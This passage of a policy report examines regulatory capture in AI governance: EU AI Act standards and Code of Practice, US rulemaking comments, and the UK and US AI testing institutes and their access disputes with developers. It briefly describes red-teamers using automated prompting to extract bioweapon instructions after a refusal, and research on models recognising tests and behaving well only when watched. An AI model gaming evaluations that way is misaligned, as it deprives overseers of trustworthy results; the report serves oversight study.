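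### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. By February 2026 it had cited none, and told the Ombudsman it was concerned about the delay. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 alone had held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies were stalling because they preferred international standards. They offered no direct evidence, and a committee writing standards on fundamental rights for the first time had other reasons to be slow.

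In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts that passed the public enquiry vote to skip the final vote. They also gave the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. These changes saved time but left the writing to fewer people.

Legislators also changed the law. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
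|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Late standards were one of the main arguments for the postponement, so slow work in a private committee, JTC 21, helped to delay public law, as waiting for RP 75 had done in offshore drilling. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards or other support were ready, or by the later dates at the latest. Parliament and the member states fixed the dates instead, so further delays in JTC 21 will not automatically postpone the duties again.

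The Commission could write its own rules, called common specifications. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw recommend this for politically disputed subjects, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no such plans but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would let a public body make the political choices, but officials would still need to ask companies what was technically possible.

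### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the Act relies on a Code of Practice until standards exist. Companies can sign the Code to show how they comply. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, to write the Code. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals signed up to take part. The chairs published three drafts, the first in November 2024, and the final Code appeared on 10 July 2025. Anyone could compare successive drafts, which JTC 21's rules prevent for its own drafts.

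Model providers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend, so the others could not hear or answer what the companies said. The workshops had a practical purpose, because providers were the only participants who knew how they tested unreleased models. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on.

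Some later changes favoured the companies. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess. The third reduced these to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Discrimination moved to a list of further risks for companies to consider. The third draft also asked companies to seek information on whether data they had obtained from others had been copied from websites that refused to allow it. The final Code dropped this measure.

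These changes match what companies wanted, but the published drafts do not show who persuaded the chairs. The chairs also had to stay within the Act, and a narrower list focuses effort on the most serious harms. The final Code kept other demanding provisions, such as requiring independent outside evaluators for the most capable models unless the company cannot find a qualified one or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

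About two dozen companies had signed the Code by early August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Using independent drafters reduced regulators' reliance on industry to write the rules, since no company had a vote on the text. The Code was also finished in under a year, while JTC 21 had not completed its standards after nearly three. But a voluntary code is of little use if the main developers refuse to sign, so the chairs had reason to avoid terms those companies would reject.

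The Code also relies on the companies after they sign it. Each developer of a highly capable model writes its own safety framework, defines levels of risk, decides, with reasons, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports to the AI Office. Regulators therefore now depend on companies in applying the rules, as they did under Basel II, rather than in writing them. The AI Office can question a company's reasoning, but the risks in the Code have no equivalent of loan defaults to check it against.

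The relationship between the Code and the Act is still in dispute. In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into possible discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the Code "general validity" across the EU through a legal act.

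### Who brings evidence to US agencies

American agencies considering a rule on AI usually invite written comments, and Wagner's theory of information capture is based on this procedure. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of the theory in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the sources that commenters cited. They searched federal records for proposed rules and requests for information that were closely related to AI and had led to a government response. They found 40 cases at ten agencies, with 13,698 comments.

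The researchers removed submissions under two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its accuracy against about a hundred comments they had labelled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for organisations that commented repeatedly. Companies were the largest group, with 709 comments.

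| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Companies | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 times |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | 8.2 times |

Companies cited mostly websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as the companies did, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to them. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

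Companies were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups and ten were companies. Of the companies' self-citations, 64% were to preprints, papers not yet peer-reviewed, but this figure comes from only 117 citations.

The study is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it may appear. Her theory concerns the total volume of material, and adjusting for length removes much of that. The researchers also excluded reports and papers attached to comments, where a flood of documents would be most visible. Citations are also a poor measure of what a company knows, since its most valuable information may be unpublished internal test results.

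Comments also do not show earlier contacts with regulators, which were the most lopsided part of the EPA's air-toxics rulemakings. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. They could not measure the effect of comments on regulators because many of the proposals have not led to rules.

### How experts think AI companies influence policy

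Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked 17 experts how industry could capture American policy on general-purpose AI. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
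| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The interviews show what informed people worried about in 2024, but they don't measure how often each channel worked. Later evidence supports some of these worries better than others.

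Agenda-setting has the most support. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues recorded 249 instances of what they regard as mechanisms of capture in news articles published around major AI events. Influence over how people talk and think about AI was among the most common categories, and the argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. But each instance is a method of influence reported in the press, which may not have changed any decision. By Carpenter and Moss's test, most of them would be evidence of attempts to influence regulation rather than of capture.

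Academic advice on AI policy can also come with undisclosed industry ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that a prominent proposal for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice-president for AI research. Undisclosed interests make it harder for officials to weigh advice, even when the advice is sound.

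AI companies have had mixed success in influencing US policy. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to protect AI developers from state laws, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order gave the industry much of what it wanted, but the administration also had its own reasons to oppose regulation. But in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. California then passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. As with the EU's Code, the companies write the frameworks themselves.

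Information management fits the evidence from public comments least well, though the experts may have been thinking of information that companies withhold, which would not appear in comment files.

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, and better access for civil society. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that lawmakers who lack knowledge of a technology turn to the dominant companies for guidance, so rules written specially for AI are likely to entrench those companies. He would instead rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, which courts can apply to any technology.

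General law gives companies less to lobby over, and JTC 21 supports his point that large firms find it easiest to take part in writing detailed rules. But courts would depend on industry too. A judge deciding whether a developer had been careless would need the developer's test records and expert witnesses who understood them, and would usually see the records only after someone had been harmed.

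## The UK AI Security Institute

A judge deciding whether an AI developer had been careless would need experts from outside the company. The UK government now employs more than 100 people with the right skills. In November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests the most capable AI models for serious dangers. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

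The AI Security Institute does not depend on AI companies for money. It reports funding of £66 million a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports a total of £360 million in government funding, compared with about $10 million this year for its American counterpart.

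The institute has no power over the companies either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for decisions to release a model and would not declare any model safe. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would give the institute binding functions, a minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

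Carpenter and Moss's test for capture applies to regulation, and the institute does not regulate. It could still fail the public by softening its findings to please companies. Ministers could also delay a law because they trust tests that the companies can stop at any time.

### What the institute tests

The 2023 plan listed four areas for testing: dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons; harm to society, including discrimination; the strength of a model's safeguards; and behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving the people in charge. The institute's current examples of its research include cyberattacks, safeguards, control of AI systems and influence over people's views, but not discrimination.

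A "red team" tests a model's safeguards by attacking it as a criminal would. The team reports what it finds to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem. The New York Times watched four experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making a biological weapon. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave a detailed answer. The team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

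The institute tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks in simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In one range, breaking into a company's network requires 32 steps, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI did it much faster.

### Staff from the companies

Much of the institute's senior expertise came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, its research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Other staff came from universities and the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in early 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

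Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Many turned down packages worth millions of dollars from AI companies, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty" in government.

Low pay probably attracts people who care about the work, as the EPA attracted officials who joined out of conviction. But staff serve for a limited time, and the best-paid jobs afterwards are at the companies the institute tests. The greater risk at the institute may be leniency towards a company that staff hope to join. The study of former auditors at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not measure this, only leniency towards the clients of a former firm.

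Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, gave up much more than salary. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic's valuation was about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for $900 billion. A £100,000 stake that grew at the same rate would have reached £22.5 million, though the real figure would be lower because Anthropic has since issued new shares.

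### Conflict rules and what is not public

The institute is part of a government department, so the general Civil Service rules apply to its staff. They must declare any shares whose value they could affect through their official work, and the department can tell them to sell those shares. After leaving, they may need permission to join a company they dealt with. This requirement applies for up to two years, or one year if they were below the senior grades. Permission can come with conditions, such as a ban on lobbying.

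These rules deal with obvious conflicts, but outsiders cannot tell how the institute applies them. It does not publish a list of staff who hold shares in AI companies, or say whether a former OpenAI employee may test OpenAI's models. The public knows about Hogarth's sale but not about junior testers' holdings, even though a small stake in a fast-growing AI company could be worth more than years of government salary.

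The institute also does not publish where its staff go when they leave, so outsiders can trace only prominent people. The witness list for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), a parliamentary hearing of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists Irving as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. Leung became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Neither joined a company the institute is known to test, but two people are too few to show a pattern.

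### Sunak's post at Anthropic

Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments before taking such a job. The committee's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit, where he announced the institute, and notes that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector.

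The committee let him take the post on its usual conditions, which barred him from using privileged information from his time in office, lobbying the government for Anthropic or advising the company on government contracts. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. The lobbying ban ran for two years from his last day as a minister in July 2024, so it had expired by the time of the dispute between Anthropic and the institute over access in September 2026. No published evidence connects Sunak with that dispute.

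Other people from Downing Street joined Anthropic. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, runs its policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role there in 2026 while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the government what would prevent commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September, three days after her letter, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

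The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, also worked for Sunak, as his AI adviser. At the parliamentary hearing in October, Booth-Smith was due to answer MPs' questions for Anthropic, and de Zoete for the institute an hour later. Kwak would see social ties like these as a route to cultural capture, but they did not guarantee the institute access to Anthropic's models.

### Access by consent

Companies decide whether the institute can test a model before release. Leading developers agreed to such testing at the 2023 summit, but a committee of MPs found in 2024 that some had not provided access, as Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the government to name them.

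Access had improved by 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had also tested Anthropic's Fable model before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

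The institute may know little about how a company made a model, even when it can test it. The New York Times reported that companies do not tell the institute's researchers how they train their leading models. The institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain some of their methods, such as how they build safeguards, but not the details of training.

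The missing information matters because the institute is studying whether models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass, and outside testers would struggle to notice this without knowing what its training included. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing, whose hazard summary left out the assumptions behind it.

The AI Security Institute can test open-weight models without the developer's permission or help, because anyone can download and run them. It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute can also test closed models once they are on sale, but by then criminals can use them too.

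### The dispute of September and October 2026

In early September the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. Anthropic offered the model only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

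On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the policy applied "because they're American companies". Two days before Politico's report, the companies had launched three more models, which the institute reportedly could not test (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

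| Model in 2026 | Developer | Did the institute test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Anthropic | Yes |
| Fable | Anthropic | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly not |

The US official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is consistent with the earlier tests only if American officials had finished reviewing those models first. Washington had already restricted foreign access earlier in the year, when it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

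The administration withdrew the request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report of 11 October, reported that American developers could again give the institute early access to their models. The reversal did not require them to do so.

The dispute exposed a second dependence that the institute's founders had not planned for. A company that wants to give the institute information may be unable to because a foreign government has ordered it not to. The FAA and the EPA had difficulty getting information from American companies, but no foreign government could order those companies to withhold it.

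MPs want Parliament to give the government legal power to obtain models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists the lack of such a power among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. But it also acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction.

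A British law could still require testing before a company sells a model in Britain, as the FDA requires trials before a drug goes on sale. If Washington again objected to sharing, the company would have to stay out of the British market or defy its own government. Such a law also would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer in Britain.

### Shared tools and joint research

The British government and the AI companies are also partners. In February 2025, on the day it renamed the institute, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's Claude models could improve public services. Ministers therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models the institute is supposed to scrutinise.

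The institute has its own agreement with Google DeepMind, which it extended in December 2025 from testing to joint research, including on how to monitor a model's reasoning. Google DeepMind agreed to share models, data and ideas, and the two planned to publish together. This work gives the institute information it could not get by testing from outside, but it also means that government researchers co-author papers with employees of a company they assess.

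The institute has used a company's tools to test that company's model. On releasing Petri, a program for auditing AI models, Anthropic said the institute had used an early version to build tests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one AI model plays a user and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and another reads the conversations and grades them. The people running Petri can choose both models.

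If Claude graded conversations with Claude, it might miss faults that it shares with the model being graded. Basel II created a related problem by letting banks use their own models to assess their loans. The institute could reduce the risk by using graders from several developers and having people check a sample of the grades. A published rule against using a company's model to make the final decision about that company's own products would also help.

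The AI industry also depends on the institute, because Petri runs on Inspect, the institute's own software for testing models. The institute gives Inspect away, and AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its evaluation tools, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Here the industry is using a standard tool that a government wrote, whereas MMS took its standards from the oil industry.

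### Evidence of independence

The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. An official who relied on company test results, as the BfR relied on glyphosate manufacturers' statistics, would have been much less likely to find these gaps. The institute attacks the models itself and keeps its own records of the results, so it has the expertise that most of the earlier regulators lacked.

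Finding faults is weaker evidence that the institute is free of influence, because companies usually want to hear about faults in private before criminals discover them. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Even a published finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking can help its developer by confirming that the product is powerful. That matters to a company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in autumn 2026.

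Other results are less convenient for the industry. The institute found that chatbots can change people's political opinions, and published the research in *Science*. On 30 November 2026 it also posted its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). That day *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. A government body trying to please AI companies would be unlikely to tell a prime minister that their main safety methods might fail.

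Some researchers at AI companies hold similar views, though. In September an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute's warning is good evidence that it does not simply reassure the public for the industry's benefit, but the warning does not show whether former company researchers brought the companies' priorities with them.

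### The critics' case and the reply

Early in 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, as SCL reported. It thought the government had focused too narrowly on AI safety at the expense of more immediate risks. According to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*, the committee wanted safeguards in the department and at regulators against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink".

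The institute's examples no longer include discrimination, which gives this criticism some support. Companies had also wanted discrimination removed from the main risks in the EU's Code of Practice. But ministers may have had their own reasons. In a letter to Parliament about the new name, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, stressed criminals' misuse of AI and possible risks from the models themselves. A government body with links to the intelligence services is unusually well placed to study both dangers.

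Other critics worry more about the institute's weakness than its opinions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider the institute, which has identified dozens of vulnerabilities, highly effective, but they argue that its early-access approach has come under threat because it relies on companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will provide access before release, report incidents, or act when the institute's assessment differs from their own.

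In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer MPs' request to meet, and had then offered a date when they would be away. De Zoete was on the witness list a month later. A slow reply is poor evidence of capture, but Parliament has few ways other than meetings to check a body that shares many of its results only with companies and certain government agencies.

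The institute's main defence is that companies share models with it because it is expert and discreet. Publishing every flaw would help criminals, and companies might stop cooperating if testers exposed their trade secrets. Refusing to hire anyone who had worked for a leading AI company would exclude many people who know how the models work. Sunak, by then an adviser to Anthropic, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

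Ministers have also become more willing to legislate. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). He compared the institute with Britain's factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors. The inspectorate was created because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone able to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has over 100 experts but no law to enforce.

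### Telling expertise from capture

The SEC study suggests a way to check whether former company staff are lenient. The institute could record who tested each model, where they used to work and how many faults they found, then compare testers assessing their former employer with everyone else. It would need about 130 assessments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one at the SEC (roughly 32% against 17%), and that is probably more than it has done so far.

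The institute could get an answer sooner by planting a known weakness in a model and asking teams with different backgrounds to look for it. Because every team would be looking for the same weakness, differences in their results could not be due to one company's models being safer than another's.

The institute could also check its tests against faults that outsiders discover after a model's release, as bank supervisors check their judgments against defaults. It could count the faults it had tested for and missed, and see whether it missed more at companies where its staff used to work. Weaknesses in AI models often emerge within weeks, far sooner than cancers caused by a pesticide. The comparison would be fair only if the institute tested every company's models equally thoroughly, because rushed tests also miss faults.

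These checks would need information that the institute does not publish. A register of staff shareholdings and former employers, with junior staff's names removed, would show how many conflicts the institute has to manage. A log of serious findings, each published after the company had fixed the problem, could record when the institute reported it and whether the company released the model anyway. If the log showed that the institute often objected before a release and that companies sometimes changed their plans, that would be strong evidence that its expertise was serving the public.

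Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 also makes it possible to compare the institute's findings before and after it. If the institute feared losing access again, it would have a motive to treat the company more gently. If its published findings on Anthropic's models after September 2026 are as severe as before, and as severe as those on OpenAI's, that fear is probably not influencing them.

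## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Like the UK institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In 2026, however, most of the interference in its work came from the US government.

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Trump administration has since renamed the institute twice.

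| Name | In use | Reason for the name |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 | Biden's policy on AI safety |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | A shift towards promoting AI development |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | A presidential order on wording |

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the center's 2025 name, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The 2026 name followed a September order for federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

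NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research. The centre runs unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and compares American systems with foreign ones. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas, starting with the spread of AI through the US economy and the adoption of American AI abroad.

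The center has to promote AI products that it also tests. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict when it regulated offshore drilling while collecting the government's revenue from it, although the center earns nothing from AI. The government gave the center this role openly, so the role is not evidence that companies captured it.

### Money, staff and testing agreements

Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts this at about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million by also counting a $10 million government loan spread over two years. On that figure, the UK institute has almost six times as much money. It also has more than three times as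 many staff.

Transformer reports that many people credit the centre with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. According to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, outside experts can also join as guest researchers or through non-profit organisations.

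OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024. The Commerce Department later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, and in May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. The agreements let the government test models before and after release. That same month, the department removed a section about the new agreements from its website without explanation.

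These agreements are voluntary. No law requires a company to submit a model or act on the centre's findings, and the centre cannot stop a release.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the centre, then dropped him within days. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and joined Anthropic's technical staff in December 2024. Reports differ on whether he had started work at the centre.

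Mitchell of the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported on 23 April that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An earlier version of the article said Burns would leave the centre. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, instead relayed a Washington Post report that Burns was already the director when he was asked to resign. Axios wrote that he had reportedly spent four days in the job, and the Associated Press wrote that the government hired and then fired him.

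| | Mitchell's account | The Washington Post's account, as MeriTalk relayed it |
|---|---|---|
| Had Burns started? | No, he was still joining | Yes, as director |
| Who made the decision? | The Commerce Department | The White House |
| Reason | The department wanted to "move in a different direction" | The White House realised he had worked for Anthropic |

More outlets support the second account, but some of them may have just repeated the Post. The department had a motive to prefer the first, which describes a change of mind rather than a dismissal. Both could be close to the truth if Burns was acting as director before his paperwork was complete.

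The administration was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time. The company had told the Pentagon that the military could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Transformer attributes Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward the company.

There was also a reasonable case against appointing him. He would have supervised tests of models made by Anthropic, the company he had just left, while officials were worried about the hacking ability of one of them, Mythos. Any leniency would probably have been strongest in his first years, as with the former auditors at the SEC. A junior tester can avoid working on a former employer's products, but a director who avoided Anthropic's models would have had no part in the centre's most important cases.

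But the government does not seem to have applied a general conflict-of-interest rule. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic, yet Christiano, who came from OpenAI, kept his senior post. The government would also have applied it before appointing Burns, whose LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic. The reported reason for his removal concerned only Anthropic, which was in dispute with the government. If that report is right, the White House removed Burns mainly because of the dispute, though his removal also ended a real conflict of interest.

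His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall had not recently worked for an AI company. He resigned after about three months. Mitchell reported the resignation on 20 July in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026) but gave no reason for it. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent director in November.

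### The June order and the end of public reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Companies had some influence on the plans from the beginning. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and were considering a working group of executives and officials to design the process.

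The order gave the main testing task to security agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified way to measure how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model had to be for the framework to cover it. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, so a company that volunteered a model might not see the full result.

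A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. The centre could still test models and share its findings inside government. Some officials thought the order had told a new group to do work that the centre was already doing.

The administration defends the policy on national security grounds. A public report on which model is best at hacking could help attackers, and the NSA has information about foreign hackers that a civilian office lacks. A White House spokeswoman called the policy a "whole-of-government effort."

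Secrecy is justified for the details of an attack but harder to justify for a summary of what a model can do. The UK institute had already published its findings on Mythos. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.

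The centre did not stop publishing completely after the June instruction. Since then, NIST's list of its publications shows three assessments of new models, all Chinese, as well as later guidance on handling incidents during AI training and draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) compared a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with American models. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, and that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did.

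Six days later the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the UK institute's cyber range, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. The testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers' help.

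One innocent explanation for publishing only on Chinese models is that they are open-weight, so a report on them reveals no trade secrets and puts no company's cooperation at risk. The centre's best-known reports before June were also about a Chinese developer, DeepSeek. But the result suits American companies, because the public can read about their competitors' weaknesses and not about their own. Outsiders cannot tell how many reports on American models the instruction held back.

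### The restrictions on Anthropic's models

Also in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and the company took them offline. Sy and Hudgins called the move unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks.

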